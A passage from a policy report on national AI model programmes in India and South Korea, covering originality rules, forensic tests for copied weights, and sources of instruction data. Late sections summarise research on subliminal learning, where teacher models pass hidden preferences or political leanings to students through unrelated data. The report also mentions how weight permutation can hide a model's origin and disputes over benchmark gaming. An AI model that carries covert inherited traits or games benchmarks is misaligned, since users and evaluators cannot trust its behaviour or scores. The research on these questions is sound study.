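Krutrim, the AI company started by the founder of the ride-hailing firm Ola, is not among the twelve, so it does not have to follow the terms of the mission's model programme. The Centre for Society and Policy nevertheless counts it among the few Indian companies working on core models.

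### Why "Indian values" has no single meaning

Even the language requirement is hard to specify. The 2011 census counted 121 languages with at least 10,000 speakers, so a requirement limited to the 22 scheduled languages would leave out about a hundred. Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, explains that Tamil marks a noun's role in the sentence with endings, so the word for "book" changes when it becomes an object or a possessor. Sindhi speakers in India use both an Arabic-based script and Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters and switch to English halfway through a sentence, so a model that does well on formal Hindi in Devanagari can still misread their messages.

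Values are harder still, because they don't follow language. Suppose a woman asks what share of her father's estate she should receive. In most of India, the answer depends on her religion. If there is no will, a Hindu daughter generally inherits as much as her brother, and a Muslim daughter usually half as much. These rules are cultural knowledge. Whether she should claim her share or leave it to her brothers is a question of values, and families within every religion disagree about it. A Tamil speaker may be Hindu, Muslim or Christian, so the language of the question doesn't determine either answer.

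Caste raises the same difficulty. A couple from different castes may legally marry, but their parents, a caste association and a campaigner against caste would each want a model to give the couple different advice. If a developer trains the model towards the most common view, the model will give minorities the majority's advice and present it as the Indian view. If the developer does nothing, the model will keep whatever view it picked up in training. The mission's call does not specify which approach developers should take or who should decide.

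The people making the choice in practice are also unrepresentative. The Centre for Society and Policy found that companies working on models cluster in Bengaluru and around Delhi. A team in Bengaluru is closer to Indian users than one in California, but a farmer in Odisha would still have little say in its decisions.

### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

*IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges* (Aryan, 2025) reports that the investment firm Bernstein argued in September 2025 that the government was spreading its money so thinly across a few start-ups that it "barely registers globally". Days later, MeitY gave BharatGen about two-thirds of a new round of funding, which concentrated the money but left the total small by the standards of American companies. Private investors have not filled the gap. Sarvam raised $234 million in 2026, but TelecomLive's *AI mission startups face funding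 gap* reports that most of the other selected start-ups have raised only a fraction of that.

Other critics would spend the money differently. The Centre for Society and Policy wants a separate funding track for small, specialised models and a shared national library of data. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing in India, supported the centre's work, but the proposal is still sensible. Business Standard reports that the minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has also said small models will be preferred. In Entrepreneur India's *Why Most AI Startups in India Don’t Succeed*, the head of an analytics company complains that computing is "on ration coupons", with long queues that slow new products. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, would judge the policy by the depth of the industry it creates rather than the number of companies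 it selects.

Sarvam's founders reply that applications built on foreign models can stop working overnight. After the American order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's top models, Kumar told Business Today (2026) that users should not "confuse access with ownership". The Indian government asked Washington for assurances against sudden cut-offs, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). In an earlier interview with Business Today (2026), the other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, said that foreign companies are dumping when they spend billions on AI and then give it away. He also said that the state should become the first customer for Indian alternatives.

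The cut-off argument is sound for services that run abroad, but Token Factory weakens it as a reason to train models from scratch, because a copy of DeepSeek or Gemma on a server in India will also keep running if its maker withdraws. Training from scratch also provides the skill to build a successor and a full record of what went into the model, but one or two strong teams could provide both. Text and speech data in the smaller languages would help every team and would still be useful when today's models are obsolete, so I would move money there before funding a dozen separate training efforts.

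### Acceptance tests for a public buyer

Testing will matter more if the government guarantees these models a market. It may ask defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to put domestic models first, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Customers who are expected to use a model can't show that it is bad by leaving. The Indian programme suggests these conditions for a contract:

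| What went wrong or unmeasured | What the developer should have to show |
|---|---|
| "Indigenous" had no definition, and Sarvam-M had a French base | Every base and teacher model by name, with intermediate versions that an outside engineer can compare with public models |
| Commissions specified parameter counts | Better results on hidden tasks than the best open-weight model with similar running costs, which the buyer picks on the day |
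| "22 languages" applied to some products only | A minimum score in every promised language, separately for reading, writing, listening and speaking, with mixed Hindi and English included |
| Nobody had to demonstrate "cultural relevance" | Results on unpublished questions from people in several states and communities, beside those of the base or rival model |
| Usage figures covered whole platforms | Monthly use of the commissioned model alone, for a year after delivery |

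Values need a different kind of test, since a score can't establish that a model is Indian. The contract could require the developer to publish how the model should handle a list of disputed questions, such as those about marriage between castes, religious conversion and inheritance. Testers would then check whether the model handles them that way in every promised language. They would also ask the same question using names that suggest different religions or castes, and look for differences in the answers that the law doesn't explain. The developer should also disclose what share of the example answers used in training were translated or came from foreign models, because a model can learn from them to give American advice in fluent Hindi.

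The mission already pays by milestone, so it could hold back the last payment until someone other than the developer has run these tests. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which MeitY announced on the same day as the call, could organise the tests through its partner universities.

A perpetual right to use a model is worth little once the model is out of date, so the licence should also give the state the weights, the training code, permission to retrain and new versions for a fixed period. The period should be fixed because a good developer with other customers would probably refuse to share improvements indefinitely. The Core criticised another IndiaAI contract, for software that checks regulatory compliance, because it ran for two years but required the start-up to share later improvements indefinitely.

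## Training from scratch and proving it: South Korea

Unlike India, South Korea defined what counts as a domestic model before it chose any teams, and it required teams to meet that definition to receive support. In January 2026 Naver, which runs the country's largest search engine, lost its place in the national competition because it did not meet this requirement.

### A competition with an originality rule

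The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the competition in June 2025. It set a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August the ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to drop one about every six months until two were left.

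Under the ministry's definition, the developer of a domestic model must have done the work from design through pretraining, so a foreign model that a Korean company has trained further does not count. Sarvam-M, which is built on a French model, would not have qualified, nor would any SEA-LION version after the first. The definition left room for dispute because almost every developer borrows design ideas from published models. It also did not settle whether all the separately trained parts of an assistant that handles images or speech had to be new.

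The teams receive most of their support as computing power. In the second half of 2026 the ministry is providing each team with about 1,000 NVIDIA B200 processors, up from 768 in the first half, as Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Running continuously for six months, 1,000 processors would supply about 4.4 million processor-hours, 17 times the amount used to pretrain Soofi S on the same type of chip.

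### The charge against Solar Open

The teams presented their first models in Seoul on 30 December 2025. Two days later Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the Korean company Sionic AI, accused Upstage of submitting a retrained Chinese model. Ko had compared Upstage's Solar Open 100B with GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The normalisation weights of the two models had an average cosine similarity of about 0.968, which Ko took as a sign that Upstage had started from GLM's parameters.

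Upstage held a public session the next day. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and intermediate versions of the model, and argued that Ko had used the wrong measure on a tiny part of it. Ko then apologised for publishing the accusation without checking it enough.

The mistake is easy to make. A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through its layers. Normalisation keeps the numbers within a steady range and then multiplies each of them by its own learned weight. Developers usually set all these weights to 1 at the start, and training tends to leave them positive and scattered around a common value. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

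cos(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ ÷ (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

It counts a shared average as agreement. Suppose two unrelated models have these four normalisation weights:

- x = (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8)
- y = (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8)

Both lists have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The products add up to 4.00 and the squares in each list to 4.16, so the cosine is 4.00 ÷ 4.16, or 0.96. Subtracting the mean from every weight leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The products of these add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. Knowing which weights are above average in one model gives no information about which are above average in the other.

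For long unrelated lists with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cosine is about μ² ÷ (μ² + σ²). Unrelated lists can therefore score 0.968 if the standard deviation is 18 percent of the mean, so Ko's figure was not evidence of copying. It did not rule out copying by Upstage either, since a real copy would also score high.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

Correlation is the better measure because it first subtracts each list's mean. For two unrelated lists of 4,096 weights, the correlation nearly always lies between −0.03 and 0.03. Investigators should also apply it to the large weight matrices, since normalisation weights make up only about 0.0004 percent of Solar Open. If a developer trains an existing model further, the new weights normally stay strongly correlated with the old ones. But a developer who wants to hide the model's origin can reorder its internal units throughout, which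 destroys the correlation without changing the model's answers. Investigators can instead compare quantities that reordering does not affect, such as each matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions.

Tokenisers provide weaker evidence. According to Upstage, Solar Open has about 196,000 tokens and GLM about 150,000, and they share about 80,000, roughly half of GLM's vocabulary. A developer who starts from another model's parameters usually keeps all its tokens, as the Swallow team did with Llama 2's. The partial overlap therefore supports Upstage's claim, though a determined copier could replace the tokeniser and keep the rest of the model. A shared tokeniser doesn't prove copying either, since Soofi S uses NVIDIA's tokeniser with entirely new parameters.

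Training logs show whether the model started from random parameters or inherited them from another model. They record the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A model with random parameters spreads its guesses almost evenly over the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 196,000 tokens, its loss begins near ln(196,000), or 12.2, and then falls steeply. A model that inherits its parameters and tokeniser usually begins with a loss below 3.

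A training log is easy to fake, so the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, are better evidence. An inspector can run an early checkpoint on sample text to see whether its loss matches the log, then repeat a short stretch of training on the recorded data and check that the result comes close to the next checkpoint. Faking a whole series that passes this test would be very hard without doing much of the training. The method requires the developer's cooperation and access to the training data. A ministry that supplies the processors can insist on both.

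### Naver's borrowed vision encoder

Comparing weights gave a very different result for Naver. Its HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think interprets images using a vision encoder, a component that turns a picture into vectors for the language model. Developers compared this encoder with the one in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and found a cosine similarity of 0.995 and a correlation of about 0.99. Two separately trained encoders could not produce that correlation by chance.

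Naver acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder, which it called a practical choice for compatibility, and said that the language model at the core was its own. SK Telecom also faced criticism because some of the code for A.X K1 resembled DeepSeek's. The company replied that the code was only for running the model and had no bearing on where the parameters came from, which is a good answer to the question of origin.

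On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams instead of the planned one. NC AI had scored too low. Naver Cloud was among the top four on points, but the ministry ruled that its model failed the originality requirement because of the Chinese encoder. The ministry said teams could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and train them themselves. It called this the minimum condition for an original model.

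Naver had a reasonable case that relying on Alibaba's encoder posed little supply risk. Alibaba can't withdraw an encoder that Naver has already downloaded, and Naver could replace it later without retraining everything. The encoder also has little effect on what a model says about marriage or debt. The ministry's best reason for its decision is that it was paying teams to learn how to build the whole system, and a team that borrows a trained part hasn't shown that it can make that part. It would have been fairer to tell the teams which components the rule covered before they submitted their models.

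### Motif's entry and exit

The ministry held another selection to fill the vacant place and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up. In August the four teams went through a second evaluation, which gave 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert assessment and 25 to users. The ministry initially announced only which teams had advanced. It published all the scores on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed, according to *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026). The last column gives each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as reported by the Korean news site iNews24. This global ranking supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points.

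| Team and model | Benchmarks | Experts | Users | Total | Global index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 35 |
| Upstage, Solar Open2 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 37 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 31 |
| Motif Technologies, Motif 3 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 47 |

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the global index, ahead of every other model from outside the United States and China, but still lost its place. The main reason was its low user scores, which were 4.8 points behind LG's, while its overall score was 3.2 points behind. The user panels were small. 49 heads of AI start-ups awarded 15 of the 25 user points, and 185 members of the public, selected by the ministry by age and sex, awarded the other 10 (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). Such panels may also be judging a model's chat window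 and search tools as much as the model itself.

The benchmark scores were also disputed. Around July, an American data company, AfterQuery, had reportedly offered the teams data and methods that could raise particular scores. The ministry said that Artificial Analysis had found no sign of systematic memorisation. *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토* (서, 2026) reports that people in the industry said this settled little, because testers see only a model's answers and can hardly work out from them what data it was trained on. For the same reason, weights and checkpoints are better evidence than a model's answers in disputes over its origin.

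The scoring gave Korean content very little weight. The global index combines nine tests of office tasks, coding, science and reasoning. A state agency's benchmark supplied the remaining 15 points and covered seven areas, including Korean. If the areas counted equally, skill in Korean was worth about 2 points out of 100. The experts and the public may have rewarded familiarity with Korean life in their own scores, but the published scheme had no separate measure of it and no measure of values.

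Some Korean academics want this to change. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University argued that a sovereign model has to fit the country's language, culture, manufacturing and security needs. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use global rankings only as a pass mark or for at most 30 percent of the score, because a higher share would direct public money towards doing well on a foreign leaderboard. Both were responding to *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) or to the wider debate it covers. Their proposals would favour different models. Choi's would need a new test of Korean knowledge and conduct, while Lee suggested measuring usability by response times, running costs and results in public services.

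### A second programme for frontier models

The best American model scored 63 on the global index in November, the best Chinese model scored 60 and Motif 3 was still at 47, according to 안 (2026), in *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*. A model would need about 60 points to reach 95 percent of the American score. Motif 3 had reached 75 percent, and the best of the three remaining teams had scored 37 in August. Index points measure ability only roughly, but the gap is wide enough to show that the original target is far off.

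The government responded with a separate programme for frontier models. In October it planned to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 NVIDIA Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion for training data, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. More than four-fifths of the money would buy American hardware. The data budget, about $600 million, is half that of the whole IndiaAI Mission and could pay for a great deal of Korean writing and judgment if the ministry spent it that way.

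Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and hopes instead to come close to the best Chinese open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The ministry first considered giving the work to the competition's two finalists. Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that it switched to an open call because giving two companies more than 10,000 processors would have looked like favouritism (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*).

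Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, including 4.6 trillion won for processors, data and staff to develop a top-tier domestic model, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). The older competition continues, and the ministry expects to name its two finalists in February 2027. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the finalists' models will have a purpose by then. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports his view that companies and public bodies would use the top-tier model if it succeeded. Bae responds that many industries need a cheaper, faster or more specialised model.

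Either kind of model will have to win users from foreign services. About 91 percent of people in Korea who used an AI app in October used ChatGPT. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the state to become the first customer for Korean services instead of developing public chatbots itself. Without buyers, even a model with a thoroughly Korean outlook would add little variety to the advice Koreans receive.

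### What the makers claim about Korean culture

Naver and the telecommunications company KT make the strongest cultural claims, and neither is still in the competition. Naver introduced HyperCLOVA X in August 2023, and its 2024 technical report describes the models as tailored to the Korean language and culture. KT, which was not among the first five, says that its Mi:dm 2.0 incorporates the values, reasoning patterns and common sense of Korean society. This claim covers values as well as knowledge, and goes further than anything the European developers say about their models.

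KT also has the most complete domestic product. In August 2026 it began selling Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro on a server with a chip from the Korean company Rebellions, according to International Business Times' *Korea's First Sovereign AI Appliance Ships* (2026). The buyers are banks, ministries and other organisations that must keep their internal networks physically separate from the internet. They can run this system without any foreign service. The chip is designed for running models, however, so KT still needs other processors to train the next one.

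LG AI Research makes the narrower claim that K-EXAONE's safety training uses a list of risks that includes matters particularly sensitive in Korea as well as those that apply everywhere. SK Telecom and Upstage put more emphasis on language and use. SK Telecom's second A.X model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion, and the company wants it to be used throughout Korean industry and daily life. Upstage is putting Solar into the web portal Daum and plans to add other Asian languages, as 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. The plan to add languages gives Upstage a commercial reason not to make Solar too distinctively Korean.

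These descriptions can help a buyer choose the right tests, but they don't replace testing. There are published scores for HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE on Korean knowledge. Testing KT's claim about values would mean comparing its model's answers with those of Koreans, which the competition did not require.

### What new weights secure

The originality rule has some benefits. A team that passes has shown that it can design and complete a large training run, so it can probably build a successor without waiting for a foreign release. No other company's licence governs the model's parameters, and people won't find a DeepSeek configuration file among its files, as they did with Rakuten AI 3.0. The model also can't inherit hidden faults or a political line from another model's weights.

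The rule guarantees much less about the content of the model's answers. The team may use a published architecture, which hardly affects values. It may also train on the same English web collections as everyone else and on text written by other models. Upstage reports that it generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the first Solar Open, which was trained on about 20 trillion tokens. The rule does not require such text to come from a Korean model.

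A team could therefore start from random weights, train on English web pages and then teach the model with example answers from ChatGPT. The model would pass all the tests of origin, because its weights would not correlate with any other model's, its loss would start near 12, and every checkpoint would be genuine. It could still give American advice in good Korean. Another team might start from Qwen, add a large archive of Korean letters and court records, and pay a thousand Koreans to judge the answers. That model would fail the rule, although its answers might be closer to what Koreans think.

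If the ministry also wants Korean models to give distinct advice, it needs a separate requirement for the training data. Teams could disclose their teacher models and the share of the training text those models generated, which an Indian contract could also require. Each team could also report how many people in Korea judged the answers. Inspectors could check a sample against the training records they already need for the checkpoints. In October the ministry was still discussing the criteria for the third evaluation with the teams, so it had time to add this requirement before choosing the finalists.

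## Writing the instruction data: translated, distilled or local

The Korean originality rule doesn't cover the example requests and answers used in instruction tuning. Developers usually exclude the requests from the training loss, as with the Hindi models Airavata and Nanda, so the model learns almost entirely from the answers.

The model picks up whatever the answers in its instruction data have in common. If most of them open with a friendly remark and give five numbered tips, the model will tend to answer that way in every language it can use. It learns what to refuse from the refusals in the examples. Moral framing depends on what the writers mention first. An answer about leaving a job to care for a parent can start with the user's career or with the parent's needs. Default assumptions are harder to spot because writers seldom state them. For example, advice on saving for old age may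 be written for someone who has an employer's pension and won't live with their children.

Instruction tuning adds much less knowledge than continued pretraining. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of instruction data to tune Llama 3.1 8B and Swallow, a model built from it by continued pretraining on Japanese. Llama tuned on Japanese examples followed Japanese requests about as well as Swallow tuned on English ones. But only continued pretraining clearly improved answers to questions about Japanese history, finance and manners. A model can therefore learn about Japan from Japanese text and still learn how to advise people from American examples.

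### Where the examples come from

Translation is the most common source of instruction data for smaller projects. *Airavata* (Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a Hindi assistant tuned on 385,000 examples in English and Hindi. Excluding a set of translation exercises, 152,457 of the examples were in Hindi, and 91 percent of those were machine-translated from English datasets. The translated examples include 4,911 conversations that Anthropic had collected to make its assistants helpful and harmless, so Airavata learned part of what to refuse from an American company's data.

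To catch bad translations, the team translated each Hindi example back into English and kept it if it scored at least 50 out of 100 for overlap with the original. This removed a quarter of the examples taken from real chatbot conversations. The check catches garbled sentences but not foreign assumptions, because a literal translation of American advice passes easily. The translation program also worked one sentence at a time. Hindi has a formal and a familiar word for "you", and its verbs often show the speaker's gender, so an answer translated this way can switch formality or the speaker's gender partway through.

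One of Airavata's sample outputs shows the result. Asked in Hindi for an apology to a customer, the model wrote an email that opens with a word-for-word translation of "I hope this email finds you well" and closes with the Hindi for "honestly", a literal rendering of "sincerely". A Hindi business letter would normally end with *bhavdiya*. When another user asked why Indians touch their elders' feet, Airavata explained the custom respectfully, but it began with the Hindi for "Hmm, that's an interesting question!" and added unrequested advice on what to do when an elder behaves badly.

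Nanda, a Hindi model from Abu Dhabi, followed much the same method. *Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat* (Choudhury, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller version was fine-tuned on about 81,000 examples: 39,000 in English, 22,000 translated into Hindi and 20,000 on safety. The team used translation because there were few good Hindi datasets. It produced both formal Hindi and the casual mixture of scripts and English that people use in text messages, and Hindi experts checked a sample. The translated examples mostly concern reasoning, while the safety examples have more local content. *Nanda Family* (Singh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety examples were expanded from expert-written prompts, some of which were specific to Hindi-speaking regions.

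*Fluent but Culturally Distant* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) found that almost every Indian-language model relies on instruction sets that are either translated or tiny. *Decoding the Diversity* (2024), a review of Indian models, describes a Tamil model tuned on a translation of Alpaca. GPT-3.5 wrote both the requests and the answers in Alpaca, so neither came from a Tamil speaker.

A team can also have a stronger model write the answers directly in the local language, which is a form of distillation. Ma and colleagues took about 454,000 requests people had typed into a public chatbot site, translated them into Japanese with the commercial service DeepL, and had either Llama 3.1 405B or Google's Gemma 2 27B answer them in Japanese. The Gemma answers worked better. Four of the five models tuned on them beat their makers' own assistants on a Japanese conversation test, including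 LLM-jp's 13-billion-parameter model. However, the scores came from GPT-4, an American model, and Japanese readers might rate the answers differently.

The source of the requests matters too. In a comparison of two models, each tuned on 49,052 English examples with answers written by Llama, the one tuned on requests from people scored 6.20 out of 10, and the one tuned on model-written requests scored 5.61. This suggests that local users' questions are worth collecting even if a project can't afford local answers. Airavata's developers did this on a small scale, asking participants to write prompts in Hindi, English or a mixture. Llama 2 70B wrote the answers, which the team then translated.

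Writing by local people is the scarcest source of instruction data. The best-known set is Aya, organised by Cohere's research lab, for which some 3,000 volunteers wrote or corrected about 204,000 examples in 65 languages. The larger Aya collection has 513 million examples, but most are translations or existing datasets rewritten as instructions. In Japan, the research institute RIKEN organised a hand-written set called ichikara-instruction. Such sets tend to be small, uneven in quality and written by a narrow group of people.

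Finally, developers can turn existing local texts into questions. *LLM-jp* (2024) describes jaster, a set that recasts Japanese language-processing datasets as requests and answers. The project used it alongside DeepL translations of two English sets. Such data is Japanese and cheap to produce, but it teaches a model to answer exam questions that users rarely ask, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Airavata used 6,055 Hindi how-to articles from wikiHow, which are closer to what users want. Some of these may be translations, since wikiHow also translates its English guides.

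| Instruction set | Who wrote the requests | Who wrote the answers | Examples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata, translated Hindi part | Mainly users and makers of English datasets | People and models, in English | 138,825 | Gala and colleagues |
| Airavata, participants' prompts | People writing for the project | Llama 2 70B, then translated | 7,577 in the Hindi part | Gala and colleagues |
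| Nanda-10B, Hindi part | Makers of English reasoning datasets | The same | 22,000 | Choudhury and colleagues |
| Dolly, translated for LLM-jp | Employees of Databricks, an American company | The same | 15,000 | *LLM-jp* |
| Ja-Self-Instruct | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 52,002 | Ma and colleagues |
| Swallow team's Japanese sets | Chatbot users, then translated | Llama 3.1 405B or Gemma 2 27B | About 450,000 each | Ma and colleagues |

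Local writing is rare because it costs much more than generating answers with a model. Ma and colleagues generated Gemma's answers on a single NVIDIA H100, and most of their training runs took under a day on four or eight H100s. If a person needs 15 minutes to write a good answer, 450,000 answers would take about 63 years of full-time work. But 10,000 answers would take about 17 months, which a national programme can easily pay for.

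### A wedding request, translated and local

An invented example shows which assumptions survive translation. An English speaker wants a small wedding but their parents want 400 guests, and they ask an assistant how to tell their parents. A typical assistant replies that it is the couple's special day, recommends a calm talk with clear boundaries, and suggests a live stream for relatives who can't come. All of this translates easily into Hindi. "It's your special day" becomes "यह आपका खास दिन है", which is correct and natural.

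A woman in Lucknow might describe the same problem differently. Her father has a list of 400 wedding guests, the groom's family keeps adding names, and she wants to know how to shorten the list without offending anyone. The table compares the translated answer with one an Indian writer might give.

| Assumption | Translated answer | Locally written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The couple, after hearing the parents | Both families, with the couple trying to influence them |
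| What a guest is | Someone the couple knows and likes | Often someone whose family weddings the parents attended |
| Who pays | The couple, or nobody mentions it | Probably the parents, which gives them a say |
| What to do first | Tell the parents directly | Ask an uncle whom the father respects to raise it |
| A good result | The couple gets the wedding it wanted | A smaller wedding with no lasting offence |

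Replacing "Emily" with "Priya" and the buffet with biryani changes nothing in the middle column. A better translator wouldn't help either, because the translation is already faithful. The right-hand column gives only one writer's view. Another Indian might tell the woman to marry at a registry office even if her relatives object. A good local dataset would include both answers, which are probably missing from the translated one.

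### Whether local examples improve cultural judgment

In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of instruction tuning in a society's main language. They gave models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba 728 short statements, each a stereotype in at least one part of the world, and asked whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise it. The models answered yes far too often.

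Further tuning on general examples unrelated to stereotypes helped in most cases. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, Alibaba's Qwen rose from 0.208 to 0.310 for the Netherlands after training on one Dutch set. Scores didn't rise steadily with more examples. Meta's Llama started at 0.371, fell to 0.355 with 10,000 examples from another Dutch set, reached 0.391 with 200,000 and dropped to 0.381 with 400,000.

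This is weak evidence for local data because little of the data was written locally. GPT-4 produced the Dutch set that helped Qwen by recreating an English set written by people, and GPT-3.5 translated another set. The Chinese set grew out of requests translated from Alpaca, with answers from ChatGPT. The gains were also clearest for the United States, where the team tuned both American and foreign models on English examples. Any extra tuning may therefore have made the models less inclined to say yes. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that it may have weakened safety training that interferes with judging offensive statements, and they can't distinguish this effect from better cultural understanding. Local fine-tuning has weakened safety behaviour in some models, so that may also be why such a score rises.

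A cleaner experiment would start with several thousand requests from local users and prepare three sets of answers: one written by local people, one by a strong model in the local language, and one translated from the same model's English answers. Developers would tune a copy of the same base model on each set, then have people in the country compare the tuned models' answers without knowing which model produced them. Comparing the first two models would show what local writers add, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of translation.

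### Inherited names and hidden traits

The inherited habit that users notice most easily is naming the wrong developer. Some assistants have said that OpenAI made them when another company did. This can happen if a developer trains on ChatGPT's answers without deleting the ones where it introduces itself. But the model may also have read some of the many ChatGPT conversations pasted on the web during pretraining, so the mistake doesn't prove distillation. A correct name is even weaker evidence that a model wasn't distilled, because a developer can remove every mention of OpenAI with a simple search and leave the tone and advice unchanged.

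Searching the training data can't reveal everything a model may inherit from its teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these lists and asked for its favourite animal. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 named the wolf in 8.9 percent of answers. A copy trained on the wolf-loving teacher's lists named it in up to 50.4 percent when given the model's standard opening prompt.

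Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the models' shared starting point. In a simplified version of their argument, the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount *d*, and the matrix *J* describes how the outputs on some set of prompts change with the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of that step with *d* is η‖*Jd*‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. If the two models started from different parameters, *d* is no longer small and the argument fails.

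In most experiments, the effect is much weaker between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and the American model OLMo in either direction. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found some transfer between different models, but substantially less than within the same model. Skills also transfer less between different models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated requests. An NVIDIA model gained almost nothing this way, scoring 9.5 percent against 9.3 percent for its control.

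However, transfer can also occur between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of the students showed a stronger preference for the animal than every comparison model did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and a different order of training text, 19 percent did, typically by less than one point. Transfer occurred more easily when the student wrote text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token, appearing in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

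Values may also transfer more widely than animal preferences. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama teachers to side with one of two American groups, for example Democrats or Republicans, on survey questions. The teachers then answered 5,000 ordinary questions from each of three tests, one of them school mathematics, and smaller models were trained on those answers. The students leaned towards their own teacher's side in every comparison, including those with OLMo or Alibaba's Qwen as the student. The teachers were designed to have unusually strong views, and the study compared students of opposing teachers, so the result is weak evidence of how far an ordinary teacher would shift a model.

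The effect also may not be robust. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, and mostly disappeared when the opening prompt differed from the one used in training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full training, but in a very small model. However, *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that hidden traits can show more clearly as the amount of generated data grows, and national projects often use hundreds of thousands of examples.

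### What this means for national models

Adapted models are the most exposed to this transfer, because their developers often take the base and the teacher from the same family, as with GPT-OSS Swallow and the newest SEA-LION models. SEA-LION's NVIDIA teacher also scored answers token by token, the method in which transfer occurred most easily. If the argument about shared starting points holds at this scale, such training pulls the model back towards its base. It could then undo part of what the local text had changed, even if every example concerned mathematics. Nobody has measured this in either case, but the developers could do so by testing the same model before and after distillation.

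Training a Korean or German model from scratch gives some protection against hidden signals in an American teacher model's answers, because the two models don't share initial parameters. This is an advantage of Korea's originality rule. But training from scratch doesn't protect against habits that are visible in the answers, and those probably matter more. For example, a model trained on thousands of replies that recommend clear boundaries with parents can learn that advice directly from the text.

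Further instruction tuning can change the outlook a model has inherited. Liu and colleagues retuned models with strong political leanings on a roughly balanced set of instruction examples, and all of them moved back to the middle. Preference training on a balanced set changed their leanings little. A team that wants to replace a teacher model's outlook should therefore include its local answers in a late round of instruction tuning rather than rely on preference training alone.

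### When distillation is the only affordable route

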